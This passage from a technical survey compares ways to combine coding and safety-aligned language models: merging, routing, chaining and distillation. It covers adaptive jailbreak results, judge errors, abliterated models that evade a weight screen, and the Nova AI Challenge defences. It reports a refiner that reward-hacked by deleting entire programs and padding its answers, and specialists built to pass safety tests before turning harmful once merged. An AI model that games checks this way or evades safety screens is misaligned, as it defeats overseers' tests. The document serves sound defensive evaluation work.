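In the example, the code vector becomes (0.19, −0.03, 0.33, 0.17). It no longer pushes against the refusal vector, but weight 4 now changes even though code training left it alone. The team tested the method on merges with the uncensored specialists at λ = 0.6:

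| Aligned model | Static: aligned | Static: plain merge | Static: SubSafe-Merge | Adaptive: aligned | Adaptive: plain merge | Adaptive: SubSafe-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20% | 46% | 18% | 48% | 54% | 36% |
| Llama | 17% | 31% | 18% | 22% | 34% | 16% |
| Mistral | 48% | 59% | 48% | 50% | 68% | 66% |

Accuracy on school mathematics stayed within 2 points of the plain merge. These results are less impressive than they look because, with an overlap of 0.99, the projection removes almost the whole task vector. The remaining change is about 8% as long, so the repaired merge is nearly the aligned model. The uncensored specialist had also added no mathematical skill for the projection to destroy. A better test would use a specialist that codes well but has lost its refusals, to see whether the method can restore refusals and keep the coding skill. Qwen's apparent gain under attack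 also vanished on the six jailbreak wordings, where the aligned model and SubSafe-Merge both complied with 76% of requests. SafeMERGE did about as well as SubSafe-Merge on the same Qwen merge, apart from a lower rate under the gradient search that also did not carry over to the six wordings.

The screen missed an uncensored specialist whose maker had removed its refusals by further training. Before merging, it answered 63% of the harmful requests, yet its overlap was 0.001, the same as a coding specialist's. Merging it raised Qwen's static rate from 20% to 47% and its adaptive rate from 48% to 62%. SubSafe-Merge lowered these only to 45% and 60%. Among six public Qwen variants that their makers had labelled uncensored or stripped of refusals, the screen missed another, which answered 42% of harmful requests with an overlap of 0.002. Testing each specialist directly with plain harmful requests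 would have exposed both.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that helpful and harmful fine-tuning change the weights in strongly overlapping directions, so there may be no separate set of safety directions to find. Checking internal signals as well as weights seems to help detect models whose refusals have been removed. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combined the two and caught 53 of 57 such models, while wrongly flagging about one in seven harmless ones. This check needs a trustworthy copy of the original model for comparison, and someone can train a model to evade it.

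Even testing every specialist directly isn't enough. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that people can build specialists that pass safety tests individually but become harmful once merged.

### How far to trust the scores

With only 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Qwen's measured rate at λ = 0.6 was 28%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 42%. Comparing responses to the same requests before and after the attack gives stronger evidence. At that setting, eight responses went from safe to harmful and none went the other way, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Across all of Qwen's mathematics merges, the estimated gap was 17 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 25. The team didn't correct for having tested 21 model settings, so single results deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

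The judges are another source of error. The two-judge rule agreed with human labels on 84% of 100 hand-labelled answers. Cohen's kappa was 0.66, which is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked the HarmBench classifier against 596 human-labelled answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless.

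Attacks seem to make judging harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that both of SkillSafe-Bench's judges often did little better than chance on answers from attacked models. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which leaves out the easy refusals and makes the judges look worse than they would on a full set. Judges also sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, which is more worrying for a two-judge rule.

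A judge can also create a difference between two equally safe models. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a short formula. If a model's true attack success rate is α, and the judge flags a share T of harmful answers and a share F of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is

$$T\alpha + F(1-\alpha)$$

Two models with the same true rate of 50% can get different measured rates even if the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If T and F are 0.90 and 0.30 for one model but 0.76 and 0.16 for the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. In a real case from Niloy and Rahaman, their simple rule-based judge scored Llama-3.1-8B at 40.8% and Llama-3-8B at 16.8%, partly because it didn't recognise refusals written with curly apostrophes. A judge based on a language model gave 18.4% and 17.2%. Merging can change a model's style, and Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*,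 found that style changes alone could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful answers.

SkillSafe-Bench has a judging fault of its own. The mathematics merges of Qwen and Llama scored safer than the aligned models on the static test, with the share of answers judged unsafe falling from about 20% to 10% for Qwen. Most of this improvement came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. HarmBench's official check, which looks for actual copying, found none in the answers, but the two judges had flagged 21% of them. The apparent improvement was therefore largely false. The gap between static and adaptive results remains, and it grows from 17 to 25 points without the copyright requests.

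The team had also decided in advance to report a general gap as their main finding only if it averaged more than 15 points, with a confidence interval that excluded 10. The gap was large for some models and near zero for others, so they instead reported that static safety doesn't predict robustness. They disclosed the change, but six models chosen for convenience can't establish that static scores are uninformative about robustness, and Mistral's low static score did match its poor result under attack. Gemma alone is enough to support the narrower claim that a model can pass a static test and fail under attack.

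### What a sound test of a merge must include

A developer should run the same tests on the aligned model, each specialist and the merged model. Without the aligned model's scores, Qwen's weakness would look like damage from merging, and the developer might spend weeks adjusting coefficients instead of changing the starting model.

The harmful requests used for testing should be separate from any used to choose the merge coefficients. They should be tried in plain form, in fixed rewordings and under at least two kinds of adaptive attack. The report should state how many attempts each attack gets and whether one success counts as breaking the refusal. Fifty requests may be enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points between merges, but even 400 leave a margin of error of up to 5 points on each rate. Showing that one merge is slightly safer than another therefore requires a large set of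 requests and a request-by-request comparison.

Coding tests and harmless requests belong in the same evaluation as the attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) attributes much of one model's apparent robustness to declining to engage, which doesn't make the model harder to break when it does engage. Beyer and colleagues point out that measuring over-refusal takes little compute, since each harmless request needs only one answer, and they recommend requests that are clearly harmless but likely to mislead a model.

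People should also read a sample of the answers and check the judge's errors separately for each model and each kind of attack. Before testing, the developer should write down which scores would stop the release. The developer should also repeat the tests whenever the merge changes.

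## Keeping the variants separate: routing and chaining

A developer can also leave each specialist's weights unchanged and combine the models at run time, through routing or chaining. Keeping the models fully separate prevents the interference that spoils many merges, but the system needs more memory and usually more time, and a request can go to the wrong model.

### Routing whole requests

The simplest router is a classifier that reads the user's message and picks a model. It might send ordinary programming requests to the coding specialist and anything suspicious to the aligned model. Only one of the two generates an answer, so the only added delay is the classifier's running time, which is short if it just has to produce a "yes" or "no" token.

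Suppose the router sends a share h of harmful requests to the aligned model and the rest to the coding specialist. If its mistakes are unrelated to which requests the two models would answer, the system's attack success rate is

$$h\,a_{\text{aligned}} + (1-h)\,a_{\text{code}}$$

where each a is one model's own attack success rate. In practice, wording that fools the router may well fool the model behind it too, so this estimate is optimistic.

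*Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues, describes a classifier of this kind that a Carnegie Mellon University team trained for a contest between coding assistants. It blocked requests instead of routing them, but its error rates suggest what a router can achieve. On a test with about equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, it caught 69.8% of the harmful ones, and 94% of the requests it flagged were harmful, so it must have flagged about 4.5% of the harmless ones.

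A router with these error rates would work poorly for the Llama-3-8B models in *LED-Merging*. The coding specialist answered 61.25% of HarmBench's requests harmfully and the aligned model 21.5%, so the routed system would answer about 33.5% harmfully. Its HumanEvalPack score would be about 40.9%, close to the specialist's 42.68%. Even a perfect router could only match the aligned model's attack success rate, and the LED and Model Stock merges of the same pair both had lower rates.

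Harmful requests are also much rarer in ordinary use than in that test. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, the classifier would flag about 70 of them along with about 440 harmless ones. Refusing everything it flags would mostly turn away people with harmless requests. Sending flagged requests to an aligned model would affect these people much less, because that model can still answer them.

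Attackers make routing even harder. During the contest, the Carnegie Mellon classifier flagged only 5% to 7% of conversations, which Naik and colleagues took as a sign that the attackers' prompts were very different from their test set. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, report that attackers did better when they opened with harmless requests and revealed their malicious purpose gradually. A router that reads only the latest message, or decides once at the start of a conversation, could easily miss that shift.

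### Routing tokens

A router can also make a separate choice for each token. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the weights. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses only one or two of them for any token:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,F_i(x)$$

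Here $x$ is the token's internal signal, $S(x)$ is the set of experts the router picks, $F_i$ is expert $i$, and the router's weights $g_i$ add up to 1.

Branch-Train-MiX, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024, builds such a model from fine-tuned variants. The developer copies a starting model, trains each copy on different data, and uses the copies' feed-forward layers as the experts. The developer then averages the other weights, including attention, and trains the combined model further so that the routers learn where to send each token. The Meta team started from Llama-2-7B and trained copies on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, with the original model as a fourth expert.

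The separation is therefore only partial. The averaged attention weights can still interfere with each other, although the further training may reduce this.

A single routing mistake affects one token in one layer, and later layers may correct it. But a model with 32 layers makes 32 such choices for every token, so a developer can't easily check them. Refusal may also be a poor fit for this design, and none of Meta's experts specialised in it. Whether to refuse depends on the whole request, and the first few words of an answer often determine whether the model refuses. If the routers favour the coding expert for those words, the model may start complying, and switching to the refusal expert afterwards may be too late.

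### Gated adapters

When the specialists are LoRA adapters on the same model, the developer can keep one copy of the large weights and control each adapter with a gate. For one weight matrix W, the output is

$$Wx + g_{\text{code}}(x)\,B_{\text{code}}A_{\text{code}}\,x + g_{\text{refusal}}(x)\,B_{\text{refusal}}A_{\text{refusal}}\,x$$

Each gate g is usually a number from 0 (adapter off) to 1 (fully on), computed from the input. If the gates were the same for every input, this would be task arithmetic with the gates as merge coefficients, so gating is in effect a merge whose coefficients change with the request or token. When both gates are partly open, the adapters can interfere just as they do in a merge. Opening only one gate at a time avoids this.

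If the starting model is already aligned, the coding adapter may be the only one needed. Closing its gate restores the aligned model exactly, including its refusals and any weaknesses. The developer could then keep the gate closed unless a request is clearly about ordinary programming, so that when routing is uncertain, the system loses some coding skill rather than safety.

The table compares the arrangements for two variants of Llama-3-8B. About 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion weights are in its feed-forward layers. The adapters have rank 16 and cover all the main matrices.

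| Arrangement | Weights stored | What runs | Added delay | Cost of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing by request | 16 billion | The router, then one model | The router's running time | The wrong specialist writes the whole answer |
| Routing by token | 13.7 billion | Shared weights and one or two experts per layer | Small with one expert, larger with two | The wrong expert processes some tokens |
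| Gated adapters | 8.1 billion | The starting model and any open adapters | Usually small | The wrong adapter is on, or two adapters interfere |
| Chaining | 16 billion | Both models in turn | The second model's full running time | A later model blocks or damages a good answer |

Chaining doesn't require choosing between specialists, since every request can go through all of them. This makes it the slowest arrangement, but a later model can catch an earlier one's mistakes.

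### The Nova AI Challenge

The best evidence on chaining comes from a 2025 contest in which Amazon had five university teams defend coding assistants against five other teams' automated attackers. Amazon built an 8-billion-parameter coding model for the contest and gave it to all the defenders. The model scored 78.0% pass@1 on HumanEval but, according to Naik and colleagues, was deliberately given weak safety training.

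The rules favoured chains because a defender could pass a request through several variants of the model in sequence, but couldn't generate several responses in parallel. Any additional models could have at most 800 million weights in total, and each response had to arrive within 45 seconds.

In each of three scored rounds, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, of up to five prompts each. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote Python code in which CodeGuru, Amazon's automatic code checker, found a security flaw of at least medium severity, or if a majority of three human experts judged that it had helped with a cyberattack. To make judging easier, any code written in reply to a malicious request counted as a success for the attacker, even if it was harmless.

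This test was adaptive in the sense used earlier for merged models. From the second round on, attackers also had 200 unscored conversations with each defender, which their programs could use to adjust attacks automatically.

The defence rate is the percentage of conversations in which no attack succeeded. To stop teams from winning by refusing everything, Amazon also measured utility on harmless programming tasks and security questions, and calculated the score as

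$$\text{score} = \text{defence rate} \times \left(\frac{\text{utility}}{100}\right)^4$$

One team in the first round had a defence rate of 87.10% but a utility of 74.66. Raising 0.7466 to the fourth power gives about 0.311, so the team scored 27.06. Another team stopped 50.30% of attacks but kept its utility at 100, so it scored 50.30. The first team would have needed a utility of about 87 to match that score.

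Each assistant's utility was scored relative to the original model and capped at 100 on each set of tasks. A team that improved the model's coding and then lost part of the gain by adding a safety component lost no points, as long as the assistant stayed above the original. The contest scores can therefore understate how much coding skill is lost through chaining.

Over the three rounds, the defenders became much better at refusing to help with attacks. The published results for all five teams add up to 587 conversations with such help out of 5,000 in the first round, and 178 in the third. The number of conversations with flawed code rose slightly, from 967 to 1,039, as attackers shifted their efforts towards it. A refusal specialist doesn't solve that problem, because a request that leads to flawed code is often legitimate. The assistant has to write better code, and several teams used a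 separate model for that.

### SecureLion step by step

Columbia University's entry, which Peng, Zhao and colleagues describe in *SECURELION*, chains three fine-tuned variants of the contest model.

The first variant, the response generator, reasons about the user's intent before it answers. In one example, a user forbids the model to apologise and demands a program for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer with traffic. The generator identifies the request as malicious, does not follow the instructions about wording, and explains in general terms what such an attack is. It answers harmless requests normally. Columbia trained it on about 135,000 cybersecurity examples, both malicious and harmless, and 62,000 ordinary coding examples.

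The second variant, the output guard, checks whether the generator's response could be used for an attack. It receives the response without the user's message, so any tricks in the message don't reach it directly. This helps most when a user has persuaded the generator that a malicious task is educational.

The last variant is the vulnerability fixer, which examines the code in the response, lists suspicious lines, plans the repairs and rewrites the program. In another example, the generator writes a function that opens an image to find its size but never closes the file, and the fixer adds the Python statement that closes it automatically. The fixer also gets hints from 139 simple detection rules, which Columbia had other language models write by comparing flawed code with repaired code.

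To test the system, Peng and colleagues replayed 5,000 attacker prompts from the third round:

| Measure | Original model | SecureLion |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with any failure | 2,115 | 495 |
| Turns with malicious content | 942 | 200 |
| Turns with flawed code | 1,541 | 317 |
| Coding tasks passed, checked by running tests | 43.31% | 51.06% |
| Coding tasks passed, judged by a language model | 99.43% | 98.28% |

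Failures fell by 76.6% in the replay of recorded attacks. This result is more convincing because the team hadn't seen these prompts while developing the system. But the recorded attackers couldn't react to SecureLion's answers. Another limitation is that a language model judged the malicious content, whereas the contest had used human experts.

### What each part of SecureLion contributed

Peng and colleagues switched the generator's reasoning and the output guard on and off separately:

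| Version | Turns with malicious content | Coding tasks passed, checked by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 942 | 43.31% |
| Fine-tuned generator, no reasoning | 642 | 51.59% |
| The same, with output guard | 260 | 52.22% |
| Generator with reasoning | 523 | 52.45% |
| The same, with output guard | 200 | 51.06% |

Fine-tuning the generator removed 300 of the original 942 malicious turns (31.85%), reasoning removed another 119 (12.63%), and the guard removed another 323 (34.29%). The guard's share rises to 62% when counted against only the malicious turns that had got past the generator.

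The whole coding gain came from fine-tuning the generator, before any chaining. The guard can withhold an answer but can't improve one, so the rise from 51.59% to 52.22% must be noise. A fall from 52.45% to 51.06% may be mostly noise too.

The fixer reduced coding skill more clearly. It cut flawed code by 75.93%, but the share of coding tasks passed fell from 52.45% to 48.56%. This drop casts some doubt on the 51.06% reported for the complete system. That figure is identical to the result for the generator and guard in a comparison that doesn't mention the fixer. The pass rate with all three parts running is probably below 49%. That would still beat the original model, and the contest capped utility at the original model's level, so the drop wouldn't have lowered Columbia's score on this kind of task.

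An earlier version of the fixer did far more harm. Columbia first trained it only on flawed programs, and it learned to change code that needed no repair:

| Fixer's training data | Reduction in flawed code | Coding tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No fixer | 0% | 52.45% |
| Flawed programs, repairs not checked by CodeGuru | 73.60% | 29.33% |
| Flawed programs, repairs checked | 82.55% | 34.37% |
| The same, plus 23,000 safe programs to leave unchanged | 75.93% | 48.56% |

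This resembles over-refusal. A refusal specialist needs harmless requests in its training data, and a fixer needs safe programs. These examples protect usefulness but make each specialist a little worse at its main job.

The counts of flawed code depend heavily on CodeGuru. The most common fault it found in the third round was a resource leak, such as a file left open, which is usually less serious than a flaw that lets an attacker run commands. When Peng and colleagues had it scan the same 48,441 Python files twice, it reported 2,120 flaws with each file in its own archive but only 668 with all the files in one. A fixer trained to pass CodeGuru's checks may therefore learn some of the tool's quirks as well as how to make code secure.

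### Carnegie Mellon's chain

In the Carnegie Mellon system, by contrast, the main model, called the deliberative moderator, both decides whether to refuse and writes the code. A second variant, the refiner, then repairs the code.

Naik and colleagues give two reasons for using two models. Earlier work had found that putting several defences into one model tended to make it less useful and worse at following instructions. A separate refiner can also check the whole program, while a model writing code token by token has only the lines written so far. Simple pattern-matching rules at the end of the chain catch common flaws if the refiner runs out of time.

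In the team's own tests, the moderator passed 68.8% of coding tasks, up from 50.24% for the contest model, and responded safely to 96.5% of malicious prompts, up from 81.8%. It also produced 98.5% fewer flaws on prompts designed to elicit them. Attackers in the contest still found ways to get flawed code from it, so the team kept working on the refiner.

Training the refiner by reinforcement learning caused further problems. When the only reward was for passing CodeGuru's check, the refiner learned to delete the entire program, since an empty program has no flaws. The team added a language model to judge whether a repair kept the program's function, but the refiner then began to write very long plans and programs to score higher with the judge.

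The final version repaired 84% to 89% of the flawed programs collected from practice rounds and the third round, compared with 46% to 57% for a version trained only on example repairs. Its score on coding tasks checked by tests did not fall. This result is better than Columbia's, although the two teams used different test sets. Naik and colleagues warn that the repair rates would probably be lower in a real contest, where attackers would adapt to the new refiner.

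The refiner roughly doubled the response time, and the team had put no limit on the length of repaired programs. In the third round, 119 of its 1,000 conversations failed, mostly because the system ran out of time, and each failure counted as a loss. The team placed third, with a defence rate of 75%, a utility of 99.10 and a score of 72.34.

If the system had defended those 119 conversations as well as it did the others, its defence rate would have been about 85% and its score about 82.1, level with the round's winner at 82.12. According to Naik and colleagues, slow hosting was partly to blame, but the main cause was the refiner's long answers. They later added a length penalty, which first reduced the repair rate on contest prompts from 95.3% to 86.8%. Longer training then raised it to 96.3%, with answers about 30% shorter than before the penalty.

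### Virginia Tech's chain and the teams that avoided one

Virginia Tech's system comes closest to combining a coding specialist with a refusal specialist. According to Sahai and colleagues, the team trained one model to handle malicious requests and another to avoid flawed code, then chained them. The team's paper, *Data is all you need almost* (2025), presents secure coding as a balance between these two goals. The team put most of its effort into the training data, including examples based on its own failures in earlier rounds. Amazon published the rankings without team names, so they don't show how well this chain did against the other teams' systems.

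The two most successful defenders relied less on separate specialists. Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* names the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign as the winner and Czech Technical University in Prague as the runner-up. Illinois trained one variant of the contest model for both safety and usefulness and added only light rule-based checks before and after it.

The Czech system, *AlquistCoder*, routes requests to different instructions rather than different models. A classifier decides whether a request is harmless, potentially harmful or in a sensitive area, and the main model gets instructions for that category. A further check can send an unsafe answer back for one more attempt. This requires only one large model and a small classifier. A wrong classification is less harmful than sending the request to a model with weak refusals, because the same trained model still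 answers.

Routing to instructions works only if the model follows them. Peng and colleagues found that security rules in the instructions had almost no effect on the original contest model. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single rule recommending a safer alternative cut the use of one risky function from 24 cases to 3, but longer lists of such rules lowered the model's coding score by up to 13.4 points. The Czech team also fine-tuned its main model, which may explain why its instructions were more useful.

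Illinois's win shows that a chain isn't necessary for a strong result, even under rules that allowed one. The contest doesn't prove that one model is better than a chain, because the teams had different training data and a panel of human judges chose the winners after trying the assistants themselves.

### What separation avoids and what it adds

Separate specialists each keep their full skill when they receive the right input. In SecureLion, for example, the generator declines malicious requests and the guard judges harmfulness. In a chain, neither skill can overwrite the other, whereas when Choudhary and colleagues merged a similar pair of skills in a much smaller model, the ability to grade harm nearly disappeared.

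The parts of a chain still depend on each other. Naik and colleagues trained their refiner on code written by their own models, because human-written code from the internet has different faults. If a developer replaces the generator, the new one may make mistakes that weren't in the refiner's training data. The developer therefore has to test the whole chain again after changing one part, as with a merge.

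None of this shows how much better a chain is than a merge of the same specialists. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Naik and colleagues report merging their variants for comparison, and Sahai and colleagues mention no weight merge in their account of the five systems. Because each team's variants share a starting model, a team could easily merge its generator and fixer and compare the merge with the chain on the same attacks, coding tasks and time limit.

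Merging the models wouldn't necessarily remove the delay. A fixer works on a finished program, so a merged model might still have to run twice, once to write the code and once to repair it. In that case, merging would save memory but little time.

Delay matters more for software agents, which call a model many times to complete one task. If a chain adds 10 seconds to each call, an agent that makes 50 calls in a row takes more than eight minutes longer. An error in one component can also affect all later steps.

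Amazon's 2026 contest moved in this direction. Under its rules, the defenders build assistants that modify and extend complete web applications over several turns. The University of Washington's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* lists finals in September 2026, an announcement of the winners in October and a research paper from every team. Those papers could provide the missing comparison if any team tests a chain, a merge and a single trained model under the same conditions.

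## Training one model instead: mixed data and distillation

With routing and chaining, a developer has to store several models and often wait for several answers. Training one model on all the data avoids both problems. It is also the natural baseline for merging, because if one training run on mixed coding and refusal data does as well, merging offers little beyond convenience. On-policy distillation, a newer option, uses the separate specialists as teachers for a single student model.

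### Mixing data against merging weights

Merging models worked better than mixing data in an early comparison by Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They started from Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights that its makers had not optimised for safety. They trained one version on general instructions, one on safety examples, and one on a mixture with 15% safety data, then merged the first two. They did this once by training the models to imitate example answers and once by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers.

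GPT-4 judged the results in six languages. Harm reduction is the relative fall in harmful answers compared with Aya 23, and the win rate is the share of general prompts on which GPT-4 rated the new model's answer above Aya 23's.

| Version | Harm reduction, imitation | Win rate, imitation | Harm reduction, preference | Win rate, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
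| 15% safety data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE with TIES | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

With preference training, SLERP beat the 15% mixture by 3.1 points on harm and 7.0 on win rate. TIES cut harm by a further 10.4 points but lost 7.4 points of win rate, while the linear merge improved win rate but was less safe. These tendencies depend on the type of training, since TIES was the least safe of the four merges after imitation training.

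The design of the comparison also favoured merging over mixing. Each merge drew on two training runs, and the team searched over five values for its coefficients, but the only real mixture they tried had 15% safety data. Their description of the set-up gives the proportions of each mixture but no common budget of examples or training steps. After preference training, the model trained on safety data alone beat the mixture on both measures. It also cut harm by 10 points more than SLERP, though its win rate was 3 points lower than SLERP's. A mixture with 30% or 50% safety data might have matched or beaten every merge.

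In a second experiment, Aakanksha and colleagues compared merging with training a single model when both approaches had the same data available. They trained one model per language, each on its own 15% safety mixture, and then merged the models. Compared with one model trained on all the languages together, the merges reduced harm by up to 6.6% and improved general performance by up to 3.8%. Every specialist had already learned both to help and to refuse before merging. Similarly, Cohere later mixed some data from other fields into the training of each of Command A's specialists.

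Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared twelve merging methods with three ways of mixing data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They concluded that merging was better, but the 2–5% gain they report over mixing is for their own method, RESM. It breaks each layer's change into its main directions, gives less weight to those that look like noise, and keeps a different number of directions in each layer. RESM also beat earlier merging methods by 1–3%, so the advantage of ordinary merging over mixing must be smaller. They don't claim that the comparison used equal training compute, and testing twelve merging methods against three mixing methods gave merging more chances to produce the best result.

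Later results are less favourable to merging. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering from one 30-billion-weight model. They measured how much of each specialist's gain over the starting model a combined model kept:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{combined model} - \text{starting model}}{\text{specialist} - \text{starting model}}$$

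Reinforcement learning on a mix of all three kinds of task recovered 88.2% on average, compared with 85.7% for task arithmetic and 32.8% for plain averaging. On the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, mixed training and task arithmetic both scored 48.8%.

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between mixed training and merging on an 8-billion-weight model. In two sets of three skills, mixed training recovered 102.3% and 100.3% of the specialists' gains, and the best merges recovered 98.9% and 99.0%. A developer who has all the data and the budget for a joint training run therefore has no strong reason to expect a merge to score higher. The main advantage of merging is still that it needs no training data.

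### How specialists teach one student

Ordinary distillation trains a student model on answers that a teacher model has written. In use, though, the student has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which may look nothing like the teacher's answers. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by training the student on what it writes itself. With several teachers, each training step works as follows:

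1. The developer draws a prompt from a collection labelled by domain, such as code or safety.
2. The student writes an answer and records the probabilities it gave to the possible tokens at each position.
3. The specialist for that domain processes the finished answer and computes its own probabilities at the same positions. It writes nothing, so this is quick.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the specialist's.

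Ma, Wei and colleagues measure the difference with the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

$$D_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t$$

Here $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the specialist assign to token v at position t, given the prompt and the answer so far. The loss for an answer of T tokens is the average divergence over its positions, and training minimises the mean of this loss over many prompts and answers.

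Suppose the prompt is a harmful request, the student's answer is "Sure here", and only two tokens are possible at each position:

| Position | Possible token | Student | Safety specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sure | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| First | Sorry | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Second, after "Sure" | here | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second, after "Sure" | but | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The divergence at the first position is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 0.75$$

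The divergence at the second position is about 0.37, so the loss for this answer is the average, 0.56. If training moves the student's probabilities at the first position to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence there falls to 0.15.

A simpler version uses only the token that the student generated. It subtracts the log of the student's probability for that token from the log of the specialist's. For "Sure", this gives ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79, and the negative score means that training makes the token less likely. "Sorry" would have scored +0.81. This version needs only one number per token from the specialist, but it is noisier.

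The method gives much more feedback than reinforcement learning, which often scores a whole answer with a single number. It seems well suited to refusals, since the student is corrected at the point where it starts to comply. However, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that aligned models often continue a harmful opening, so a safety specialist may give poor corrections once the student has begun a harmful answer.

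In the three-domain experiment, on-policy distillation recovered 93.7% of the specialists' gains, compared with 82.4% for training on the specialists' written answers. The distilled model fixed 50.4% of the software bugs, close to the software specialist's 51.2%. Ma, Wei and colleagues also used on-policy distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. It raised the share of bugs fixed from 67.8% to 73.4%, compared with 74.2% for the teacher.

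### Six specialists that had drifted apart

In November 2026, Liang, Qu and colleagues reported a harder test in *Branch and Consolidate*. They combined six specialist models that had moved a long way from their starting model, a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each had gone through large-scale training on example answers and then reinforcement learning. The six covered instruction following, perception, multi-step business tasks, business understanding, general reasoning and reasoning in a specialised domain.

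| Method | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Training on correct specialist answers | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Weight averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.42 | 37.1% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Full recipe | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Specialists, each in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

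The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists beat the starting model by only 3.57 points on average, so the full recipe's lead over TIES is about 2 points. Also, most of the tests are private.

The simple methods were also at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues used a fixed coefficient of 0.5 for task arithmetic and trained every method that required training at the learning rate from their own recipe. Xie and colleagues found that training on specialists' answers works best at about five times the learning rate of on-policy distillation, so 10.7% is probably too low for that method.

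A second experiment, with public models and tests, is more convincing. It used five specialists, in medicine, law, finance, instruction following and tool use, all trained from the same model with 4 billion weights. The specialists' average score was 71.0, compared with 44.1 for the starting model. Weight averaging recovered 26.1% of that gain, plain distillation 71.0%, IM-MOPD 94.1% and the full recipe 97.5%. The recipe's lead over the best earlier method was much smaller than in the first experiment.

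Among other additions to plain distillation, the recipe trains on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model doesn't, since random questions often teach the student nothing new. Replacing them with random questions lowered recovery from 91.3% to 77.4%, both measured before a final refinement stage.

It also changes how the loss treats long answers. Plain distillation averages over all tokens, so the fields with long answers dominate. Liang and colleagues average within each answer, then within each field, then across fields:

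$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k\in R}\frac{1}{|B_k|}\sum_{x\in B_k}\frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t\in T_x}\ell_{x,t}$$

R is the set of teachers, $B_k$ is the set of prompts assigned to teacher k, $T_x$ is the set of positions in the answer to prompt x, and $\ell_{x,t}$ is the divergence at position t. Going back to a plain average over tokens lowered recovery to 60.7%.

The choice of average matters when combining code with refusals because refusals are usually short. If half the prompts are harmful and get refusals of 100 tokens, while the other half get programs of 1,900 tokens, refusals would account for 5% of the loss under a plain token average and 50% under the balanced average.

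The last major addition is a "self-teacher", a frozen copy of the student from before distillation. It supervises the student on a separate set of questions that the starting model already answers well, which limits how far the student can drift. Without it, recovery fell to 60.8%. A self-teacher copied from an aligned starting model could presumably help preserve refusals in the same way, although Liang and colleagues didn't test this.

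### Why the recipe starts from a merged model

Before distillation, Liang and colleagues average the weights of the starting model and all six specialists. This average alone recovers 24.1% of the gain, but distillation starting from it recovers 91.3%, compared with 71.4% when distillation starts from the original starting model.

Their explanation is that a specialist can correct the student most easily when both assign high probability to many of the same tokens. To measure this overlap, they list each model's 32 most probable tokens at a given position and count how many appear on both lists. For the general-reasoning specialist, the overlap with the student rose from 68.8% (about 22 tokens) to 75.3% (about 24) after averaging. It rose for all six specialists, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

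*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit with five specialists in tasks that combine images and text. The starting model scored 58.1, and an equal-weight merge scored 67.6 without any further training. Distillation that began with the starting model took 200 updates to reach 67.6. After 50 updates, distillation that began with the merge scored 69.8, compared with 66.5 for distillation that began with the starting model.

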